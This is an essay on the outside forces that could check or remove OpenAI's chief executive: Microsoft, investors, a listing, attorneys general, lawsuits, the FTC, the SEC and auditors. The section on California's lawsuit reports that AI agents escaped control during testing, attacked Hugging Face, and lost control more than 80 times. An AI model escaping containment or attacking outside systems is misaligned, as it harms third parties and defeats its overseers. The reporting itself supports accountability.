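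A finance chief can be a reasonable interim chief executive. On 12 November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after 33 years, effective immediately and without public explanation. Nvidia put its finance chief, Colette Kress, in charge while the board searched for a successor. Friar could probably do the same for OpenAI if Altman left without resisting. If he resisted, she would also have to persuade the researchers to stay, and she has led none of them.

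Before voting to dismiss Altman, the directors would want to know whether Friar or Chen would take the job and defend the decision to the staff. The board failed to get that commitment from Murati in 2023. But asking would mean telling an executive who works for Altman that they were thinking of dismissing him.

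## What Microsoft and other investors can force

Besides staff, a new chief executive would need computers and money. In November 2023 OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of both, and Microsoft's support for Altman made his dismissal much harder to sustain.

### How Microsoft helped undo the dismissal

Satya Nadella described Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI under oath at the Musk trial. Piedmont Exedra reported that Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023, including $10 billion in 2023, and supplied cloud computing and custom-built supercomputers. In return, it received a share of profits, OpenAI's know-how and an "exclusive" license to build commercial products from OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI could also do so. Microsoft could place 20 employees inside OpenAI and take part in "major decisions" that affected its use of the technology.

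None of this gave Microsoft a vote on who ran OpenAI. Nadella testified that he had not known about the dismissal beforehand and that a director should have called him, since Microsoft was the company's "largest investor and strategic partner". When he asked the directors for specifics, he got no clear answer, though he mentioned there might have been some "jealousies". "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

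Nadella offered Altman and Brockman jobs because, he told the jury, "we wanted to hang on to the band." He feared that employees would leave en masse once Brockman had followed Altman out. He also wanted to reassure Microsoft's customers and to stop the two men from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's AI company, xAI.

Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff was so powerful because Microsoft already had the computers and a license to the same technology, and would have had the people too if the staff had left. Google could have matched the salaries and the computers, but not the license. Nadella described no threat to switch off OpenAI's computers, and the offer was strong enough without one.

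Musk's lawyer confronted Nadella with his podcast remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in AI if OpenAI had imploded. He had reason to play down any control over OpenAI, because Musk was also suing Microsoft, alleging that it had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. But his answer is quite damaging to the idea that the board was in charge, because the directors were negotiating with a partner that could survive OpenAI's collapse.

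Microsoft could have used the same position to help the board. If Nadella had backed Murati and offered the staff no jobs, employees would have risked much more by signing their letter. He might have considered this if the directors had given him evidence against Altman, but they had kept him out of the decision and then could not explain it to him.

He also had some influence over the next board. The jury saw texts in which he and Altman discussed new directors.

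### What Microsoft holds now

After Altman's return, Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the nonprofit's board. It gave the seat up in July 2024, while competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining its ties to OpenAI. As an observer, Microsoft could at least have heard about a dispute with Altman before the directors acted, but now it depends on the directors or Altman to tell it.

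Microsoft owns voting shares in OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, after the October 2025 recapitalization. An unofficial table of OpenAI's owners, which The VC Corner notes is labeled "estimated/reconstructed", began circulating in April 2026. The table lists Microsoft at 26.79 percent and the Japanese investment group SoftBank at 11.66 percent, according to Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft’s 17x Gain*. Longport's *Leaked OpenAI Equity Structure* adds 25.8 percent for the Foundation and 3.47 percent for the chipmaker Nvidia.

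Microsoft's real share is probably falling below these figures. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. Once the new investors have paid in full, they should own about a seventh of the company, which would reduce a 27 percent stake from before the round to about 23 percent. According to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, Microsoft's annual report for the year to June still gave 27 percent. But it gave that figure alongside the $135 billion value from October 2025, so the percentage may also date from then.

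The exact number matters little to whether Altman keeps his job. Even on the table's figures, Microsoft, SoftBank and Nvidia together hold 42 percent, far short of the two-thirds that shareholders need to remove a company director.

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI matters more than its votes. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the two companies have revised the contract at least three times since the start of 2025. The table lists the main changes. In it, Azure is Microsoft's cloud service and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.

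| Subject | Earlier terms | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for OpenAI | Microsoft the only cloud supplier until January 2025, then with a right of first refusal | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Azure | Azure remains the primary cloud |
| Selling OpenAI's models to developers | Through Azure | Through Azure until AGI | Through any cloud, with products normally arriving on Azure first |
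| Microsoft's license to models and products | No rights after AGI | Until 2032, including after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | A percentage | Until experts confirm AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total |

These changes freed OpenAI from some of Microsoft's control but took a bargaining tool away from the nonprofit's directors. Under the early agreements, Microsoft had no right to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI, and the nonprofit's board decided when that had happened. The directors could in principle have ended Microsoft's access to the most valuable models by declaring AGI. The October 2025 terms require an independent panel to verify any such declaration, and extend Microsoft's rights past it. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, its payments to Microsoft no longer depend on technical progress either.

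Microsoft also has more to lose from a crisis at OpenAI than it did in 2023. If it cut off OpenAI's computing, it would lose business from one of its best customers. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox brought in, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, according to CentrumXP.

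Microsoft also has little promised money left to withhold, because it had paid $11.9 billion of its $13 billion commitment by the middle of the year.

### Whether the new suppliers have weakened Microsoft's hold

OpenAI had agreements with Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services before April (Foley, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, 2026). In February it had expanded a $38 billion contract with Amazon by $100 billion over eight years, according to index.vn. Denise Dresser, then OpenAI's chief revenue officer, complained in an April memo that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers. Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell everywhere, and in exchange it stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned from reselling OpenAI's products (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026).

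If the board dismissed Altman today and Microsoft became hostile, OpenAI could turn to other computing suppliers. It could not move everything quickly, because data centers take time to build and other customers already use most of the existing ones. But Microsoft could no longer threaten OpenAI's whole computing supply, and Amazon would have a commercial reason to help the directors.

New suppliers do much less to weaken the threat that defeated the board in 2023, that Microsoft would hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft can still hire them, and its license would let them keep working with OpenAI's existing models and products until 2032. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft may also develop AGI without OpenAI, so a few hundred researchers might be even more useful to it now. But hiring them would damage an investment worth far more than the $13 billion Microsoft had promised by 2023. Nadella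 would probably first try to keep OpenAI together, under whichever chief executive could calm the staff.

The directors would also have more partners to reassure if they dismissed Altman. OpenAI's Azure and Amazon commitments alone come to nearly $390 billion. Suppliers borrow heavily and spend years preparing to fill orders of that size, and the board would have to convince them that OpenAI still intended to pay. In 2023 a conversation with Nadella might have secured most of the outside support the board needed. Today the directors would have to win over several competing companies, any of which might tip off Altman if asked in advance.

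### Money that comes with conditions

Investors without a board seat have already forced OpenAI to restructure by attaching conditions to their money. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not convert its for-profit business and remove the cap on returns within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

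OpenAI completed the recapitalization two months before the deadline, and SoftBank finished paying in December. The investors got ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. In May 2025, under pressure from California and Delaware, OpenAI had abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control, but SoftBank paid anyway. This suggests that investors cared much more about their returns than about who appointed the directors.

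SoftBank's deadline also gave the two attorneys general leverage. OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if they delayed, so it had a strong reason to accept their conditions. An investor's ultimatum can therefore help an outside authority whose cooperation the company needs, even when the investor does not want stricter oversight.

The 2026 round has a similar condition. Amazon promised $50 billion, but $35 billion of it depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). No reported condition requires Altman to remain chief executive. But if the board dismissed him and that delayed a listing, OpenAI could have to wait for the $35 billion, unless it reached the milestone first.

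The condition could also work against Altman if investors decided that he was the reason OpenAI could not go public. They could then cite the same $35 billion as a reason to replace him. They wouldn't need a vote to press for this, because OpenAI still needs to raise money and they can refuse to provide it.

Investors have recently shown some reluctance. In September OpenAI proposed to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October the target valuation was $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the fund manager Coatue leading the round (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*). On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI was now seeking no more than $20 billion because demand had fallen short (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). But investors' reluctance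 is limited, since $1.25 trillion is still nearly 50% higher than the valuation in March.

### What a stock-market listing would add

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a listing, saying it expected the news to leak. It said the listing "may be a while" because some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). Later that month Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, and news of a possible delay hurt SoftBank (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

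A public offering would first give investors more information. OpenAI must publish its prospectus at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. The prospectus has to include the company's certificate and bylaws, which should show how many directors it takes to dismiss Altman and whether a simple majority can change that rule. OpenAI would also have to disclose dealings above $120,000 in which a director or senior executive has a material interest, which should cover at least some of its dealings with Helion, Cerebras and Sierra.

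A listed company must also report within four business days when its chief executive leaves, though it need not say why. The directors could again publish a few vague sentences, as the board did when it dismissed Altman in 2023. But if a company director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, and its executives know of the disagreement, the company must describe it and publish any letter the director sends about it. This rule does not cover Kolter and Christiano, the directors most likely to resign over safety, because they sit only on the Foundation's board.

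Listing on one of the main American stock exchanges would not by itself require OpenAI to have a majority of independent directors. The exchanges normally require one, but they exempt companies in which one shareholder has more than half of the votes for electing directors, and the Foundation has all of those votes. OpenAI would still need an audit committee of independent directors, and the California memorandum separately requires an independent majority on the board.

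Taylor could still fail a stock exchange's test of independence. Under the New York Stock Exchange's rules, a director is not independent if he works for another company that pays the listed company more than $1 million a year and more than 2 percent of its own revenue. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds AI agents for businesses, so its payments to OpenAI might exceed both limits. Nasdaq compares the payment with the recipient's revenue, a test Taylor would pass much more easily because OpenAI is so large.

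A public listing would also make shareholder lawsuits easier. Under Delaware law, shareholders need at least 2 percent of a private company's stock to sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit with its public purpose. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is about $25 billion, so only a few investors, such as Microsoft and SoftBank, could sue alone. Once a company is listed, $2 million in stock is enough.

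A shareholder suit would still be hard to win. Delaware law protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. A shareholder who thought the board had been too lenient with Altman would probably lose under this rule. One who objected to a safety delay would have an even weaker case, since OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions. A challenge to a contract in which Altman or another director had a personal interest would have a much better chance, because the directors' loyalty would be in doubt.

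As long as the Foundation names the directors, new shareholders could not vote in a different board the way shareholders in an ordinary listed company can. An activist investor could buy 10 percent of OpenAI and campaign publicly against Altman, but could not put anyone on the board without the Foundation's agreement. Buying the whole company against the Foundation's wishes would not work either.

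A listing might even make directors more hesitant to dismiss Altman. OpenAI's shares had no public price in 2023, but after a listing everyone would see within minutes how investors had reacted to a dismissal. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 10 percent fall would erase $125 billion in market value, including roughly $30 billion of the Foundation's wealth. The price could recover once a good successor arrived, but the directors would have to stand by their decision until then. A public price would also make it harder for them to ignore investors who had turned against Altman.

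### When investors would want him gone

In 2017, Uber's investors forced out Travis Kalanick, a founder and the chief executive, who was much better protected on paper than Altman. Kalanick and his close allies held shares with extra votes, which gave them a majority. But that February a former engineer published an account of sexual harassment at the company, and a string of other scandals followed, including a lawsuit accusing Uber of using stolen self-driving technology. On 20 June, five large investors with about 40 percent of the votes sent Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign. He did so within hours, though he kept his seat on the board.

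More than 1,000 Uber employees signed a petition to bring Kalanick back, but this was fewer than one in ten, and no rival had offered to hire them all. The investors were united and could point to trouble that was already public. Kalanick was also a large shareholder, so he stood to gain if Uber recovered without him. Uber hired Dara Khosrowshahi from the travel company Expedia that August and went public in 2019.

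OpenAI's investors faced nearly the opposite situation in 2023. They saw a board endangering a successful company, and no scandal that was costing them money. They trusted Altman to raise funds and keep the researchers. The directors complained that he had not been candid with the board, which investors could regard as the board's problem as long as the business was growing.

Investors would probably try to remove Altman if he began to cost them more than a change of leader would. He might, for example, mislead them about OpenAI's finances or sign contracts that enriched his other companies at their expense. Repeated failures to raise money or complete the listing could have the same effect more slowly. Investors could then do roughly what Uber's did: agree among themselves, tell Altman privately that they would put up no more money while he stayed, and ask the directors to act if he refused.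 He has no extra votes to block them, and six of the Foundation's directors would be enough to remove him.

Investors would be much more likely to resist if the directors dismissed the chief executive over a danger that had not yet hurt the business. Suppose he had hidden a failed safety test from the committee three months before the listing, while revenue was rising. The directors would have good grounds to dismiss him, but investors would take an immediate loss to prevent a harm that might never happen and would fall mostly on other people. Clear evidence might still persuade some investors, especially if the failure could lead to lawsuits or intervention by regulators.

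Investors might also want to remove Altman for being too cautious. He has said he would stand up to them if OpenAI had to stop developing AI. If he stopped development while rivals carried on, investors might call for a chief executive who would restart it. The Foundation could refuse, and its duty to the mission might require it to.

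## What courts, regulators and outside auditors can do

In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. This is the clearest case since Altman's return in which outsiders made OpenAI's leaders change a major decision.

### The plan OpenAI gave up

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert the nonprofit into a for-profit company. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice. Her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the terms. The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, investigated for about a year and a half, according to its statement *Attorney General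 Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

OpenAI gave up the part of the plan that would have left the nonprofit as a minority shareholder with no control. It kept most of what investors wanted. The business still became a public benefit corporation, removed the caps on returns, and gave investors ordinary shares. The two states then spent several months negotiating the safety conditions.

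Bonta and Jennings had this much influence because OpenAI needed both offices to let the restructuring go ahead before SoftBank's deadline. A state lawsuit could have made OpenAI miss that date even if the state eventually lost. Musk, former employees and several nonprofits were pushing in the same direction, but only the attorneys general could give OpenAI the assurance it needed.

They have now given it, so they can no longer withhold it. They will next have similar influence if OpenAI wants to change the Foundation's rights, perhaps when it lists its shares.

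The talks were about OpenAI's structure, and neither state is known to have asked for a new chief executive. Most outside bodies have more power over what OpenAI does or discloses than over who runs it. In the table, costs include fines, damages and legal bills.

| Body | Remove Altman? | Block a decision? | Force disclosure? | Impose costs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's and Delaware's attorneys general | Only through a court, for serious misconduct | Through a court | Yes | Yes |
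| Other states' attorneys general | Very unlikely | Through a court | Yes | Yes |
| Private plaintiffs such as Musk | Only if a judge agrees | Only if a judge agrees | Yes, if the case gets far enough | Yes |
| Federal Trade Commission | Very unlikely | Through an order or settlement | Yes, mainly to the agency | Yes |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Through a court, for fraud, once OpenAI is listed | It can hold up a public share sale | Yes | Yes |
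| Congress | No | Only by passing a law | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Auditors under the White House accord | No | No | Depends on their contracts | No |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | No | No | Within limits OpenAI can impose | No |

### How California and Delaware can enforce their terms

OpenAI and the California Attorney General agreed that San Francisco's Superior Court would settle any dispute over their memorandum. The memorandum lists no penalties, so a judge would choose the remedy, most likely an order to comply. If OpenAI released a model after its Safety and Security Committee had told it to stop, the Attorney General could ask for a temporary order, which California judges can grant within days.

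The memorandum also makes it hard to rush a change past the state. The 21-day notice of a proposed change does not count as filed if it leaves out material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

Bonta's promise not to object to the recapitalization depended on OpenAI having told him everything material. If OpenAI did not, he could argue that the promise no longer binds him. But investors have since put more than $100 billion into the company, and a judge would be very reluctant to unwind the whole transaction.

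The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public. Teri Olle, whose organization belongs to the coalition, called the unresolved questions "a potential liability for all current and future OpenAI investors". Bonta cannot rewrite the terms alone, because the memorandum ends only if both sides consent in writing. But he could threaten a separate lawsuit, and OpenAI would have good reason to negotiate while preparing a prospectus.

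Neither state's published terms cover the dismissal of a chief executive. In a fight over the leadership, the states could mainly defend the directors' right to make the decision. If six Foundation directors replaced two company directors and Altman's supporters refused to recognize the replacements, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specializes in business disputes, could decide who validly held a seat or an office. The court treats such cases as urgent, but they usually take weeks. In the meantime, the judge can order both sides not to make major changes.

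This would have helped little in 2023, when the board already had the legal power to dismiss Altman. A judge can rule on who the chief executive is but can't make 700 employees work for that person.

An attorney general can also ask a court to remove a charity's leaders for serious misconduct, and this has worked against a chief executive who seemed impossible to remove. In August 2020, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued the National Rifle Association, a nonprofit gun-rights group, and asked the court to remove Wayne LaPierre, who had led it for about three decades. LaPierre resigned in January 2024, days before the trial. A jury then found that he had misspent millions of dollars, and the judge barred him from any paid position there for ten years.

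Removing Altman this way would be harder. LaPierre worked for the nonprofit itself, whereas Altman's job is at the company it controls. A judge could more easily remove him as a Foundation director, but he would keep his job. The state would also need proof of something like self-dealing, since a general lack of candor probably would not be enough. New York took more than three years to get rid of LaPierre.

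### California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack

When Bonta took OpenAI to court, he relied on general California law instead of the memorandum. His office opened a formal investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and then subpoenaed OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The state wants a court to make OpenAI change its business practices and pay civil penalties (Lecher, *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, 2026).

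The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from models during testing, missing signs that agents had escaped, and assuring the public throughout that it was testing under strict control. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". In August, OpenAI had already announced more isolated test environments and more monitoring. That may weaken the argument for a court order, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled people before the attack.

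OpenAI also told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, a number the public had not known. How alarming this is depends on what OpenAI counted, since the total might include brief lapses that harmed nobody as well as the Hugging Face attack. The state complains that OpenAI would not give details of all the incidents and answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

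One of California's claims against OpenAI is that it has created a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). A public nuisance is something that endangers or obstructs a whole community, and states have made the same claim against opioid makers. If the state wins, the judge can order OpenAI to end the danger. The order could set rules for how the company tests its models, and Altman would have to obey them even if his board sided with him against them. But the case could easily last for years, and by then OpenAI will be testing very different models.

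The lawsuit may matter sooner as a source of evidence. The state can demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath, so it could find out when the SSC first heard about the earlier escapes. If the evidence showed that Altman had kept them from the committee, the directors would have a reason for dismissing him that employees and investors could read for themselves, which the 2023 board lacked.

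The state sued the Foundation and the company, but not Altman, so the directors have to defend their own supervision. They may be slow to say that Altman misled them while their lawyers are arguing that OpenAI acted responsibly. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a routine practice in California that can allow the state to add people later.

Bonta can also enforce SB 53, California's AI safety law, and only he can sue for its penalties. Not For Private Gain noted that some people believed OpenAI had broken the state's AI safety laws when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A public finding that the company had ignored its own safety policy would probably hurt it more.

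Florida sued Altman personally, along with five OpenAI entities, on 1 June 2026 over the risks of ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits, and court orders. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses Altman and OpenAI of putting speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety.

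A lawsuit against Altman personally gives him more reason to be careful than a fine on the company does, although companies often pay their executives' legal costs. If a court ruled that he had committed fraud, the directors would find it hard to keep him as chief executive, even though Florida is not asking for his removal.

### Musk's lawsuit and who else can sue

Musk asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, which no state has publicly sought. He also asked it to dismantle the for-profit company and order up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (18 May 2026) reported that after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that he had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the case.

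The jurors found that Musk had known about the conduct he complained of for too long before he sued. The verdict form shows that they answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The cutoff for the first claim was 5 August 2021, according to The American Bazaar, and the cutoffs for the other two fell in November 2021 and August 2022.

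So no court has decided whether Altman and Brockman betrayed the nonprofit, or whether a judge should remove them if they did. Gonzalez Rogers was holding a hearing on possible remedies when the jury said it had finished. Even if Musk had won, she might have hesitated to remove two executives whom the nonprofit's directors wanted to keep.

Musk said the day after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court is not known to have ruled. His chances look poor. Whether he sued in time is mainly a question of fact, and *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported the judge's view that substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such rulings can be appealed only in "a very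 rare circumstance". If Musk won, the case would probably return to the lower court for further proceedings, with Altman still in his job.

Musk and Shivon Zilis, the former OpenAI director, had also asked Bonta to let them sue on the public's behalf as relators, private people who bring a case in the state's name with the attorney general's permission. Bonta refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce a charity's purpose, even when that purpose is to benefit all of humanity. This helps explain why the critics behind the petition published by the San Francisco Foundation asked Bonta to act instead of going to court themselves.

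Musk lost because he sued too late, but the deadline would not stop Bonta in the same way. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets, so Bonta could still challenge events as far back as the creation of the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. OpenAI would reply that he reviewed its structure in 2025 and chose not to object.

A Foundation director could also ask the Court of Chancery to enforce their right to see the nonprofit's records, which might help Kolter or Christiano if managers withheld something. Large shareholders can sue over the company's duty to balance profit with its mission. Employees can sue if OpenAI illegally punishes them for reporting a danger, but not just because they think it has abandoned its mission.

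### Federal investigators

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News, the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, who may include Altman or his colleagues. The agency would receive any testimony first, and the public might not see it unless the FTC brought a case.

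The FTC would be very unlikely to remove Altman, but it could limit what he decides alone. In 2019 Facebook settled an FTC case by paying $5 billion and accepting an independent privacy committee on its board. The settlement reduced Mark Zuckerberg's control over privacy even though he had enough votes to choose Facebook's directors. He could not dismiss the committee's members by himself, and he had to certify personally that the company was following the order.

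OpenAI already has a safety committee, but the Foundation can change the committee's authority after notifying California. An FTC order could make that authority much harder to weaken and could require OpenAI to give the committee its own staff. FTC orders often last 20 years, which is longer than most chief executives keep their jobs.

Congress has opened an inquiry into Altman's investments, and a group of state attorneys general has written to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares. Congress can subpoena documents, question Altman under oath and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but it can't dismiss or fine him. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, so new committee chairs will decide how far to pursue the inquiry.

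Testimony to Congress creates a public record that can cause problems for a witness later, even if it leads to no penalties. Altman told senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and critics have since faulted that statement because of his small indirect stake through Y Combinator.

The SEC has more direct power. Before OpenAI can sell shares to the public, the agency's staff will review its prospectus and can keep asking about Altman's stakes in suppliers until the answers satisfy them. If the SEC believed he had defrauded investors, it could ask a court to bar him from serving as an officer or director of any public company. Once OpenAI was listed, a ban would remove him even if OpenAI's board, employees and Microsoft wanted him to stay.

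The SEC sought such a ban against Musk in September 2018, after he wrote that he had secured the funding to take Tesla private. Tesla's shares fell about 14 percent the next day. Musk settled the day after that, paying $20 million and giving up the chairmanship for three years, but he stayed on as chief executive. A ban would have hurt the shareholders the SEC was supposed to protect, and the SEC would face the same problem with Altman. As in 2023, the belief that the company needs its leader would make removing him seem too damaging, but this time a regulator would be making the decision.

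### Auditors and embedded assessors

OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders inspect its work. In September 2026, it and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know exactly which standards they must meet.

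Financial auditors show how much outside inspectors can do with legal backing. At a listed American company, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, so the chief executive can't simply replace one who asks awkward questions. If an auditor finds serious lawbreaking and the directors do nothing, the auditor must escalate the matter, and the SEC then learns of it. Investors usually panic if an auditor refuses to approve the accounts.

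The accord gives AI auditors no comparable legal power, because a company can ignore a voluntary commitment without breaking the law. The auditors could still be useful if OpenAI's directors chose them and received their reports directly. An auditor hired by Altman's managers would find it harder to tell the board that those managers had hidden something.

OpenAI announced a second arrangement in mid-November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations that will study OpenAI's work from inside: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each agrees on a scope with OpenAI and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

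Some such limits are reasonable, since a report on an unfixed security flaw could help attackers, and OpenAI has trade secrets to protect. The agreed scope of a study may matter more. METR and Redwood Research's study of the Hugging Face attack covered only one week in July, so however honest it was, the directors could not learn from it who had ignored the earlier signs.

The assessors do not work for Altman, and they will see things that part-time directors would otherwise hear about only from managers, though they can't stop a release or fire anyone. An assessor who resigned in protest would also be harder to dismiss as a disgruntled employee. It would help the SSC most if all four assessors were allowed to report their findings directly to its members before OpenAI edits anything for publication.
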